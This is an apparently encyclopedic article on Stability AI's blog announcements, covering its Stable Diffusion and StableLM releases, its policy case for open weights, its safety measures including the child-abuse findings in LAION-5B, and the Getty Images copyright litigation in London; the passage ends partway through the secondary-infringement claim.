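# Stability AI's blog and its announcements of open image and language models

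## The company, its blog and the models it announced

Stability AI is a London-based artificial intelligence company founded in 2019 by Emad Mostaque and Cyrus Hodes. It became widely known in August 2022, when it helped release Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Anyone with a suitable graphics card could download the model and run it at home. Models for text, sound, video and 3D objects followed. By August 2026, with a new chief executive, Stability AI (2026) was presenting itself as a maker of products for "professional creatives across music, gaming, and entertainment".

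Stability AI announces most of its releases on its own blog, which also carries policy papers and company news. One page of the blog's index, *News*, lists twenty posts from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Seven present new models or tools, eight are about chip makers, computer makers and cloud providers, four introduce new executives or directors, and one reports an investment.

Stability AI sometimes edits posts after publication. *Announcing the Open Release of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, from June 2024, carries the line "Edited on July 5th". The edited post puts the model under the "Stability Community License" in one paragraph and the "Stability Non-Commercial Research Community License" in another, so a reader cannot tell from the page which terms applied on launch day. Other changes carry no notice. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *19th April 2023*, quoted the company's first language-model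 post on the day it appeared. In that post, "StableLM" has since become "Stable LM", and "tokens of content" has become "content tokens". Both changes are harmless, but a copy from the day of publication is a safer source when exact wording matters.

### Weights, and how a prompt becomes a picture

In an open release, the company mainly gives away a file of numbers called the model's weights. A neural network learns by adjusting millions or billions of internal settings, its parameters, until its output fits the training examples, and the weights are the final values of those settings. Anyone with the file can run the model without asking permission, and can alter it. A base model has been trained on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller one, such as a single illustrator's drawings, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

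An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, often under conditions. Stability AI usually calls such models "open". Its *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), filed with the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, applied the word to any model with publicly available parameters. Open source in the strict sense also requires the freedom to use the software for any purpose and access to everything needed to change it.

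Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. Diffusion models make an image by removing noise step by step; a latent one does this on a compressed version of the image, the latent. The research group behind the first version, CompVis at LMU Munich, gave the details in two documents, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* and CompVis' *README from CompViz/stable-diffusion*. When a user types a prompt, four things happen:

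1. A text encoder, a network of 123 million parameters that had earlier learned to match pictures with captions, turns the prompt into lists of numbers.
2. The program fills a grid of 64 by 64 cells, four numbers to a cell, with random noise.
3. A second network, of 860 million parameters, takes in the grid and the encoded prompt and estimates which part of the grid's content is noise. The program subtracts some of that estimate and runs the network again, typically a few dozen times.
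4. A decoder expands the cleaned grid into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels.

A color picture of that size consists of 786,432 numbers, 48 times as many as the small grid's 16,384. The method works on a home computer because all the repeated work happens on the grid.

Training runs the other way. The researchers compressed a real image into its grid, mixed in random noise ε, and had the network predict that noise from the noisy grid z, the noise level t and the caption c. Training pushes down the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖², where ε_θ is the network's prediction. For version 1.4 CompVis left out the caption in a tenth of the examples, so the same network also learned to remove noise with no prompt at all. The program can then compute both estimates and exaggerate the difference between them:

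guided estimate = estimate without prompt + s × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

A larger s ties the picture more closely to the prompt, at some cost in variety.

### The two posts of August 2022

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, of 10 August 2022, announced the model's release to researchers, and the company's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, of 22 August, announced its release to everyone else. Together they set the pattern for later posts, with credits, training data, hardware, a license, a demo and many promises.

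The company credited Patrick Esser of Runway, a maker of AI video tools, and Robin Rombach of the Munich group with leading the work. It thanked two volunteer research communities, EleutherAI and LAION, and listed its own generative AI team after them. It also acknowledged ideas from OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, rival image models whose makers kept the weights private.

The training data came from LAION-5B, a public index of 5.85 billion image links with captions (Willison 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). The index contains no images, so anyone training on it has to download them from the sites that host them. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists 237,000 training steps at 256 by 256 pixels on the part of the index with English captions, then 194,000 steps at 512 by 512 on 170 million larger images. For later checkpoints the researchers used LAION-Aesthetics,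 a subset of perhaps 600 million pairs. LAION selected it with a program that predicts how beautiful people will find an image, based partly on ratings from early testers of Stable Diffusion. Nobody had removed duplicates, and the model card lists "some degree of memorization" of repeated images among the model's limitations, which is relevant to the copyright suits that followed.

Stability AI wrote that the model had trained for a month on "our 4,000 A100 Ezra-1 AI ultracluster". The A100 was Nvidia's leading data-center chip at the time. CompVis listed only 256 A100s for the training run, in 32 machines with eight each. Stability AI called the cluster "our" own, but Amazon Web Services supplied the computing power, according to TechnoLlama's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The post also reported that more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day.

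The public release came with a license, the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), or OpenRAIL-M, which lets anyone use, alter and share the model, including for profit. Anyone who shares a copy must include the license, and anyone who builds a service on the model must show the license to that service's users. Users must also accept a list of forbidden purposes, from which Willison picked out breaking the law, generating false information, discriminating against individuals and giving medical advice. Because of these limits, the model is not open source in the strict sense. The limits are also hard to enforce against someone running the model at home, and Stability AI described ethical and legal use as "your responsibility". The software package included a filter for unwanted images, which was on by default and easy to adjust.

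People could first try the model on a free demonstration page, or use DreamStudio, the company's hosted service, for faster results. The released version, 1.4, needed 6.9 GB of graphics memory, which a good gaming card could provide. Stability AI promised versions for AMD chips and Apple laptops, along with animation, better variants and tools to reduce harm.

Within a week, Willison had found instructions for running the model on an Apple M1 laptop, a free interface for home use, a Photoshop plugin in development, and people who turned crude colored sketches into finished scenes. None of them needed the company's permission, because the model could be downloaded rather than used only through a website. The company's record on these promises is mixed. The public release came twelve days after the first post, as announced, and versions tuned for AMD hardware did eventually appear. On 10 August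 the company also promised "open synthetic datasets" built from the testers' images, but it did not mention them again in its announcements of Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, 3 or 3.5.

### From Stable Diffusion 2 to 3.5

Stability AI released version 2 in November 2022. Its announcement, *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, introduced a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, which LAION had developed with the company's support. The release also added image generation at 768 by 768 pixels, a separate model that enlarges images fourfold, and "depth2img", which estimates the depth of a scene and repaints it while keeping its shape. The denoising network stayed about the same size. The company claimed that the encoder "greatly improves" image quality, but many users disagreed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* described the encoder as the most important change, because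 prompts that had worked with version 1 depended on the old encoder. Two weeks later, in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI conceded that its filter against adult content had also removed a great many ordinary pictures of people. It loosened the filter and trained the model further.

SDXL 1.0, released in July 2023, was a much bigger step. Its base model has 3.5 billion parameters, and a second model refines the result in the last denoising steps, bringing the full pipeline to 6.6 billion. It generates images natively at 1024 by 1024 pixels and, according to the company, runs on graphics cards with 8 GB of memory. Stability AI's *Announcing SDXL 1.0* called it the "world's best open image generation model" and described the tests as "conclusive", citing preferences collected on the company's Discord server and through external testing. It gives no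 percentages or number of raters. It is also inconsistent about the model's size, with a heading that reads "The largest open image model" above a sentence that says "one of the largest".

The company previewed Stable Diffusion 3 in February 2024 as a family of models between 800 million and 8 billion parameters. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3*, the family combined two changes. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, now did the denoising. A different training method, flow matching, taught it to move from noise to picture along a nearly straight path, which can take fewer steps. The company said a technical report would follow "soon" and released it within weeks. A major machine-learning conference later published the paper.

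The first open release in the family was the 2-billion-parameter Medium model in June 2024, while the larger versions stayed on hosted services. Stability AI claimed success with hands and faces, which image models tend to get wrong, and attributed this partly to a latent with sixteen numbers per cell, up from four in the first version. The launch went badly, and in October the company wrote in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* that the model "didn't fully meet our standards or our communities' expectations".

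With version 3.5, Stability AI finally released a model of the top size it had promised. The Large model has 8.1 billion parameters, Large Turbo makes a picture in four steps, and Medium, which followed a week later, has 2.5 billion parameters. Stability AI claimed, citing its own analysis, that Large "leads the market in prompt adherence". It acknowledged that the same prompt would produce more varied results, and vague prompts less predictable ones, a trade-off it accepted because it wanted a base that others could fine-tune. Medium needs 9.9 GB of memory, excluding the text encoders, which is 3 GB more than version 1.4 needed in August 2022. The company still described Medium as designed for "consumer hardware".

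The posts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 named LAION-5B as training data, but the announcements from SDXL on do not identify the training data. TechnoLlama reports that SDXL was also trained on subsets of LAION-5B. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* found downloadable weights, no training code, an unclear account of the data, and a license not approved by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source.

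### StableLM

On 19 April 2023 Stability AI announced StableLM, its first language models under its own name, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The base models' license allowed commercial use. The new training set contained 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), three times as many as The Pile, EleutherAI's public text collection. The company credited the data for the models' "surprisingly high performance" and noted that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, but it gave no benchmark scores.

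The code repository published with the post, Stability AI's *StableLM* (2023), was more exact. A table shows that both models had so far been trained on 800 billion tokens, about half the dataset. The hand-picked samples include a short Fibonacci program that cannot run because it calls a function the model never defined.

Stability AI promised to follow these with models of 15 to 65 billion parameters. The repository listed three of them as "in progress" and a fourth model, with 175 billion parameters, as "planned". The company released none of the four. In March 2024 it said its base language models had about 1 to 7 billion parameters. It also mentioned models of about 70 billion, which it had made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama. The largest base model it ever released, Stable LM 2 12B, came out that April and was still smaller than any of the models it had promised.

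The company also promised details of the dataset "in due course" and a full technical report "in the near future". In early 2024 it published a report on a different, smaller model, Stable LM 2 1.6B, but it seems never to have published one on the original StableLM models.

The later models were better documented and competitive for their size. Stability AI told the US agency that Stable LM 2 1.6B and similar small models from Google and Microsoft reached "nearly half the performance of GPT-4" at a thousandth of the size. This comparison makes all three look better than they were, because the benchmark the filing cites, MMLU, offers four answers to each question. Blind guessing therefore scores 25 percent, and GPT-4 scored about 86. Development then stopped. As of October 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *StableLM* recorded no changes to the StableLM repository after 8 April of that year. In December 2026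 the menu on Stability AI's homepage offers audio, image, video and 3D models, but no language models.

### How many people built on them

The same filing contains the best available measure of uptake. In February 2024, Stability AI counted 78,493 altered versions of 18 open model families on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The figures below cover only versions that third parties made and published.

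| Family | Developers | Variants | Downloads of variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 4,560 | 12,132 | 11,622,000 |
| Mistral and Mixtral (Mistral AI) | 1,570 | 4,955 | 4,544,000 |
| SDXL (Stability AI) | 1,417 | 2,036 | 916,330 |
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 160 | 637 | 95,000 |
| StableLM (Stability AI) | 128 | 258 | 18,550 |

Llama had 47 times as many variants as StableLM and more than 600 times the downloads. The comparison with Pythia is perhaps more telling, because Stability AI had helped with that academic suite and had cited it in April 2023 as a forerunner of StableLM. People downloaded Pythia's variants five times as often as StableLM's.

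SDXL did far better, and the table probably understates its lead. The count covers only Hugging Face and leaves out every other version of Stable Diffusion, while developers shared many of their modified image models on other sites. Comparing an image model with language models is imprecise, but the gap is wide enough to show that many developers adopted the company's image models and few adopted its language models. The company compiled these figures for a filing in favor of open models, and had no reason to understate StableLM's numbers.

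### Who released version 1

Stability AI's account of who was behind its best-known release, Stable Diffusion, changed between August 2022 and April 2023. In August it said Esser and Rombach had led the work. In November it still described version 1 as "led by CompVis", their research group, though Rombach was by then on Stability AI's staff. In the StableLM post five months later, the company wrote that it "drove the public release of Stable Diffusion" and mentioned no researchers. CompVis had thanked the company for a narrower contribution, "a generous compute donation", and the copyright line of the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* license names Esser and Rombach "and contributors".

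A footnote in Stability AI's March 2024 filing, however, attributes the release of Stable Diffusion 1.0 to the CompVis team and that of 1.5 to Runway. The company dated its own "exclusive development" of the series from late 2022. In the same paragraph of the filing, it claimed that Stable Diffusion models underlie up to 80 percent of all AI-generated images. That estimate dates from August 2023, weeks after SDXL came out, so a large share of those images must have come from the versions that the footnote attributes to others.

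The question mattered legally by this time because the picture agency Getty Images was suing the company in London. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court held the company responsible on the trademark claims only for versions offered through its own platforms. PPC Land's *High Court rules Stable Diffusion training does not infringe copyright* explains that it was not liable for the copy on CompVis's GitHub page because that release came before the company's commercial involvement. That reason fits poorly with the post of 22 August 2022, which directed readers to both the weights and DreamStudio.

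Most of these statements can be true together. The company supplied the computing power, ran the beta test, helped settle the terms of release and announced the model. The researchers designed and trained the model and held the copyright. "Drove the public release" is a fair description of the company's role but would be misleading as a description of the researchers' role. The company has tended to claim the release in publicity and to disclaim it where responsibility was at issue. In its funding announcement of August 2026, it again took sole credit, saying that Stability AI "sparked the generative AI revolution with the release of Stable Diffusion" without mentioning Munich or Runway.

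## The case for open release and the safety measures offered with it

Stability AI made its fullest case for open models in two papers for American policymakers. Stability AI (2023) wrote the first for a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law and introduced it in the blog post *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight* on the day of a Senate hearing that May. The second is its March 2024 filing with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

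### Why the company wanted models to be open

Both papers make much the same claims. Outsiders can inspect an open model and test it for flaws rather than having to trust the developer, as they do with a closed one. Small developers can build on it without paying for the original training, which *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* put at nearly $5 million for a language model with 70 billion parameters. Users such as banks and hospitals can keep control of their data by adapting the model on their own machines. Open release also helps safety research, since anyone can retrain the model to reduce bias or toxic output and share the result.

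Good evidence supports the claims about inspection and safety research. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) used 4,703 prompts drawn from real users to show that Stable Diffusion could produce inappropriate pictures even when the prompt looked harmless. The paper also proposed a way to suppress such pictures without a separate filter program. This method would have been hard to develop from outside a closed service.

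But weights reveal little about the data a model was trained on. In 2023 the company called for both open models and open datasets, arguing that open datasets let outsiders check for quality, fairness and bias. In its 2024 filing, the company defended the release of weights and mentioned datasets only in passing. By then its announcements no longer named its training data.

The claim about data control is probably the strongest of the four, because no data has to leave the user's machine. It is also awkward for Stability AI, because the same privacy protects people who misuse the model.

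### From suggesting rules to opposing them

In his cover letter to the senators, Mostaque noted that he was one of the few AI chief executives to have signed an open letter "calling for greater caution". His summary left out that the letter, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

The paper then suggested that cloud providers might report customers' very large training runs, because larger models could carry a greater risk of misuse or weaponization. It also suggested that developers of extremely powerful models might need security guidelines. The company wanted the government to consider funding a public model of its own.

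By March 2024, governments were adopting rules of roughly this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports from developers who used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and the EU's AI Act, then nearly final, required notification and testing from 10^25. Stability AI called such thresholds "coarse proxies for risk", since the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do or what defenses already exist. It wanted officials to start from a model's realistic capabilities, estimate how much risk remained after all safeguards, and weigh that risk against what would be lost by restricting the model.

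Stability AI worried more that reporting would lead to licensing, where a developer needs official permission before training or releasing a model. One proposal it cited would have covered at least about 250 open models and exposed violators to fast-track prosecution. The company argued that licensing conditions would be incompatible with open release, and that American courts had treated advance controls on publishing code as a free-speech problem since the encryption cases of the 1990s. It also pointed out that Photoshop and WhatsApp require no such permission, although people use both for fakes and scams. It saw little evidence that open models added much to what search engines already offer on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

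The reversal is smaller than it looks, because the 2023 paper never endorsed licensing and already warned that overbroad rules could wipe out open innovation. The company had treated computing power as a sign of greater risk, but now considered it a poor measure of risk. A likely reason is that its own loose suggestions had come to resemble actual rules, and stricter ones were under discussion.

The Photoshop comparison seems weak for image models in particular, because Stable Diffusion can turn a sentence into a convincing fake in a few seconds, while making one by hand takes skill and time. The filing advised the government to assume that open equivalents would quickly follow closed models, and noted that Stable Diffusion had approached the quality of DALL-E 2 within about four months. If that is right, restricting one company's release would delay access only briefly, but it also means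 that any harmful ability in a closed model will soon be available without that model's controls.

### The objection that nobody can take the weights back

ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) relayed TechCrunch's warning, made before the public release, that "bad actors" could train the freely available components on inappropriate content.

On 22 September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion's release, Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, asked the National Security Advisor and the White House science office to restrict access to models like it (Foundation for American Innovation, *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI*, 2022). Eshoo contrasted Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2, which ran on OpenAI's servers and blocked many requests. People had already used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women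 and pornography depicting real people. She argued that the license forbade illegal content but could not prevent it, and that users could easily get around the bundled filter. Nobody could know the scale of the misuse, because it happened on private computers.

Eshoo supported wider access to AI and praised the company's general aim, but she complained that the company knew, or should have known, what would happen. She quoted a message in which Mostaque told users who wanted to make offensive images to do so on their own graphics cards once the model was out. She proposed export controls, which might have delayed later models but could not have retrieved the one already released.

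A year later, Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection made the same point about an older version of Stable Diffusion. "We can't take that back," he said in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023).

### Four layers of defense

In its 2024 filing, Stability AI concedes that open models "pose unique challenges" in preventing misuse, and that no single measure will eliminate it. The company describes four imperfect barriers, each controlled by different parties, and argues that together they make "an effective defense".

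| Layer | What the company listed | When someone runs the weights privately |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Filtered training data, safety training, use licenses | Filtering and safety training still shape the model, but further training can weaken them; the license still applies on paper |
| Deployer | Filters on prompts and outputs, watermarks, provenance metadata | The company's servers play no part; tools bundled with the code work only if the user keeps them |
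| User | Laws on fraud, abuse, defamation and privacy | Still apply, if investigators can find the person |
| Platform | Detection by social networks, search engines and streaming sites | Still works on images that people post there, with fewer signals to go on |

Barriers add up only if a person who gets past one still has to face the next. Someone who runs the model on their own computer avoids all the controls on the company's servers at once. That leaves filtering of the training data as the main safeguard the company controls.

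### Filtering the training data

Stable Diffusion 2 was the first version for which the company announced that it had filtered adult content out of the training images. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reported the reason Mostaque gave on the chat service Discord: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model". (NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexual content.) A model that has learned about both can combine them into sexual images of children, so the training data had to exclude one or the other.

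The filter was a program from LAION that gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be explicit. According to the model card, Stability AI set the threshold at 0.1, which excludes even pictures that the program scores as probably harmless. Users complained of censorship, and one group, Unstable Diffusion, planned to raise money for unrestricted models. Mostaque answered that users could add adult content themselves, since adding material to a model is easier than removing it. He may have calmed the critics, but he also conceded that the filter only determines what the model has learned by its release.

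Stability AI described the looser filter for version 2.1 as "less aggressive". According to the model card, as reproduced in Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the company trained the model for another 55,000 steps at the old threshold and then for 155,000 steps at 0.98. A picture with a score of 0.9, far over the old limit, was now acceptable. The blog's statement that the filter "still stripped out adult content" was therefore true only of pictures that the program rated as almost certainly adult.

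Version 1 had relied on the software's bundled, adjustable filter, which checked finished pictures. In the release post, Stability AI wrote that the filter removed outputs that "may not be desired by the model user", but it was never likely to stop users who wanted such pictures.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of online services, published a study checking LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) compared digital fingerprints of the indexed images with databases of known abuse images. Some fingerprints match only identical files, while others, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also match slightly altered copies. Searches for similar images and automatic classifiers then found more candidates for outside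 organizations to verify. The researchers did not look at the abuse images, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, and they reported the links to child-protection centers in the United States and Canada.

404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the researchers found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside organizations confirmed 1,008. That is about one suspected image for every 1.8 million entries in the index. The researchers wrote that the illegal pictures need not have changed a model's output drastically, because it can produce abuse images by combining what it has learned about sex with what it has learned about children. But they thought the pictures probably had some influence, and that repeated copies could reinforce the likenesses of particular victims.

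LAION took its datasets offline at once. Stability AI told O'Brien and Hadero that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion and had taken "proactive steps" since it took over exclusive development. This answer covers version 2 onward but leaves out version 1.4, which the company had announced and linked to in August 2022. The company said it had not released the older version that the Stanford study called the most popular for explicit imagery. The filter it cited also looked for adult content in general and did not compare images with lists of known abuse material.

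The study is the best example of the outside scrutiny the company had promised the Senate, and it was possible because LAION-5B was public. Outsiders cannot run the same check on Stable Diffusion 3.5 without knowing which images it was trained on. The NTIA filing does not mention the study, which came out three months earlier.

In August 2024 LAION removed more than 2,000 of the suspect links from its index and published the cleaned version. The same week, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, though copies remained on private computers. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of old research models. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* noted that a Berkeley researcher had asked Runway about the model a few days earlier.

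Later evidence suggests that the old version mattered more than its successors. Partnership on AI (2024) published a case study by Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology against child sexual abuse. Thorn had found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was widely used to make abuse material. It considered the model a "uniquely high risk", partly because its training data contained abuse images and partly because it had learned from explicit pictures of adults alongside innocent pictures of children. Mostaque had warned about this combination in 2022. Of the AI-made abuse images in Thorn's sample, 82.8 percent looked photorealistic, up from 66 percent in its earlier analysis.

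The problem has continued to grow. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counted 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025 that showed realistic child sexual abuse. The total covers AI-generated material in general, so it does not show how much came from Stability AI's models.

### Hosted filters and missing labels

The company has much more control over its hosted services than over its openly released models. In a transparency report on the year to April 2025, Stability AI described filters that block forbidden prompts, a classifier for images and videos, and a check of every uploaded image against Thorn's database of known abuse material. Human moderators review flagged content and a sample of the rest, and can close accounts.

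Hosted images also carry metadata that follows C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. The company includes the model's name and version and cryptographically signs the record, so that a social network can read it and label the image.

In April 2024, Stability AI adopted *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* with Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, and promised to include provenance "by default in any image or video that our models output". It has not kept that promise for its open models. In its transparency report, the company admits that these models do not add provenance data when they generate an image. Its safety page, *Stable Safety*, now mentions provenance only for content from hosted services.

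The record is similar for watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture itself. Stability AI said in its 2024 filing that it applied imperceptible watermarks to images from its hosted service and included watermarking tools by default in its open code. In its transparency report, the company says that watermarking methods other than C2PA had reduced image quality and that it was still looking for better ones.

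This also weakens the fourth layer. The filing suggested that platforms could treat missing metadata as a warning sign and review photorealistic images from new accounts. But ordinary photographs often lack this metadata too, so its absence alone is weak evidence.

### What a license can reach

Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since 31 July 2025, sets the current rules for users. It expressly covers people who run the weights themselves, and it bans all sexually explicit content, including lawful content between adults. The stated penalty is loss of access to the company's products and services, which has little effect on someone who already has the weights. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) describes enforcement of such policies as uneven across digital services in general.

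The policy did affect businesses. Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, removed Stability AI's core models from its image generator the day before the rules took effect (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025). A company with a public website and customers has to take a license seriously, so licenses can influence which models are easy to use online.

The company relied mainly on the law to address misuse on private computers, and it admitted that the law had gaps. In March 2024, distributing intimate images without consent was not yet a federal crime, and the company supported making it one.

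### Pledges and how the company reports on them

By March 2024, Stability AI had signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments and a British government statement on child sexual abuse and AI. It partnered with the Internet Watch Foundation that July, and in February 2026 it announced that it had joined the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child exploitation.

Almost everything known about how well Stability AI has kept these promises comes from the company itself. The Thorn agreement required it to report on its progress each year, which it did by submitting its own transparency report. Portnoff and Simpson (2025) state in *Safety by Design* that Thorn did not audit what any of the participating companies reported.

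Some of the company's claims in that report go further than its checks can support. It lists the amount of abuse material detected in its training data as "0%", but it had compared only "a subset" of its current data with lists of known images. It also says it tested all its models for the ability to produce abuse material and found no problems, but those tests mostly used prompts for adult nudity as a stand-in. A British police unit tested Stable Diffusion 3 before release and could not get it to produce abuse images, which is stronger evidence, though for only one model family.

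Stability AI sent 13 reports to the American clearinghouse for child abuse material during the year. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* gives 516 for 2025. The two companies offer different products to different numbers of users, so the gap could reflect less misuse at Stability AI, weaker detection or fewer uploads. The 13 reports cover only what Stability AI detected through its own services, and it has no comparable way to count what people make with downloaded weights.

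## Copyright suits and what the company said about training data

Stability AI defends the way it trained its models as fair use, the American rule that permits some copying of protected works without a license. It made this argument in two statements to the US Senate in 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, Ben Brooks, the company's head of public policy, told a subcommittee that July that training was an "acceptable, transformative, and socially-beneficial use of existing content".

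Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not ideas, facts or general structures. According to Brooks, a model learns only these unprotected elements, such as how light interacts with water or what people mean by "bleak". He said it learns them from patterns that recur across billions of captioned pictures and does not depend on any single picture. He denied that models "collage" or "stitch" works together. The word "collage" came from artists who had sued the company that January and called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool".

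Brooks showed the senators a generated hand with nine fingers as evidence that the model does not make collages of existing images. A program that pasted in photographs of hands would presumably have got the number of fingers right. This is a good argument against literal collage, but a model that produces mostly new pictures could still reproduce a few images that appeared many times in its training data.

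The company's wording became more careful within months. In July, Brooks wrote that the model "does not store the material in this training data". Late that year, in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Brooks claimed this only for a "properly trained model".

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public in August 2022, its post described the model quite differently, as "a single file that compresses the visual information of humanity into a few gigabytes". The phrase is compatible with what Brooks told the Senate if "visual information" means general patterns. But most people understand a compressed file as a smaller version of the original that they can open again, and that reading helps anyone arguing that the weights contain copies.

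### Are the weights a copy?

Training a model on pictures involves copying them, which nobody in the litigation seriously disputes. Stability AI told the High Court of Justice in London that this meant downloading each image to Amazon's storage service and then making temporary copies in the memory of the graphics chips. In the United States, fair use is a possible defense for such copying.

A separate question is whether the model's weights are themselves a copy of the works used in training. If they are, everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, and the company that offers them is distributing copies. The company could then be liable in countries where no training took place, and this risk is greatest for a developer that gives its weights away.

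Stability AI's expert witness, Professor Brox, gave the court a calculation showing that the weights of version 1 cannot hold all the images in LAION-5B. The images take up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times less. Spread over 5.85 billion images, the weights come to about 0.6 bytes per image, less than a single letter of plain text takes up.

The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures "nearly identical" to a training image. A technical primer that the parties had agreed on explains how. Each training image shifts the network's weights slightly, but other images in the same batch shift them in different directions, so patterns that many images share usually have the most influence. An image that appears many times shifts the weights repeatedly, and the network may then use some of them to memorize that picture, especially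 if it has little in common with the rest.

Version 1 was particularly exposed to this problem because nobody had removed duplicates from its training data. The company's claim that models do not store their training data seems right for almost all images but too strong for a small number of repeated ones. Brooks partly conceded this in July 2023, when he told senators that reducing duplication would lower the risk of a determined user generating "a lookalike work".

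### Opt-outs and a resignation

Brooks also said the company had collected more than 160 million opt-out requests from artists and would honor them when training new versions of Stable Diffusion. The number must refer to individual works rather than people, and equals just under 3 percent of the entries in LAION-5B. Artists could search the dataset for their pictures on *Have I Been Trained?*, a site run by the startup Spawning.

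The offer left the work to the artists, who first had to learn that the dataset existed. It also applied only to future models, not to weights that people had already downloaded. Brooks added that the datasets were collected in compliance with robots.txt, a file that website owners use to tell automated programs which pages to avoid. Following robots.txt is a poor substitute for getting an artist's consent, because illustrators don't control the file on other people's websites where their work appears.

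It is hard to tell what happened to the 160 million requests. SDXL 1.0 came out later the same month, probably too soon for them to have made much difference. The company may have kept its promise, but by then its announcements no longer named the training data, so artists have had no way to check whether their works were used.

Ed Newton-Rex, who led Stability AI's audio team, resigned in November 2023 and publicly rejected the company's argument that training on copyrighted work is fair use. American judges deciding whether a use is fair consider four factors, including its effect on the market for the original work. Newton-Rex argued that generative models can produce works that compete with the ones they were trained on, and he did not see how such training could be fair use. His team had already trained a working music generator, Stable Audio, on licensed recordings.

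Mostaque replied that this was an important discussion and referred to the company's submission to the US Copyright Office, which defended training as fair use. In the statement to the Senate forum, Brooks wrote that training "does not interfere with the use and enjoyment of the original works". This is true in the sense that training leaves the original works unchanged, but it does not address Newton-Rex's worry about whether anyone would still pay for them.

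The legal factor concerns the market for the particular works that the developer copied. Brooks came closer to addressing this when he predicted that people would continue to value human work, as they did after smartphones and word processors arrived. He may be right, but his prediction was about creative work in general.

### Getty Images in London

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in January 2023. Getty made six claims and dropped three before the judgment of 4 November 2025.

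| Claim | What Getty alleged | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stability AI copied millions of its images to develop the model | Getty abandoned it |
| Outputs | The model generated pictures that infringed its copyright | Getty abandoned it |
| Database right | The company infringed Getty's rights in its image database | Getty abandoned it |
| Secondary infringement | The company imported and distributed an infringing copy, namely the model | The judge dismissed it; Getty appealed |
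| Trademarks | The model generated pictures with Getty and iStock watermarks | Getty won in part |
| Passing off | Those watermarks misled the public | The judge declined to decide it |

Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom. British copyright law covers copying done there, and the Amazon computers were abroad. Stability AI had tried and failed to have the claim thrown out in 2023, so the parties argued about it almost to the end of the trial in June 2025. Getty gave up the output claim partly because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, which gave Getty most of what it wanted. The database claim depended on the other two.

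The High Court therefore never decided whether training on Getty's pictures was lawful. The judge, Joanna Smith, formally dismissed the abandoned claims in a follow-up ruling in December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She insisted on stating in the order that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest, in Britain or elsewhere, that she had ruled on them.

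That left secondary infringement as the main copyright claim. Under British law, a business infringes copyright if it imports or distributes an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion qualified because its training had involved unauthorized copies and people in Britain had downloaded the resulting model. Getty said it should not matter that the computers were overseas.

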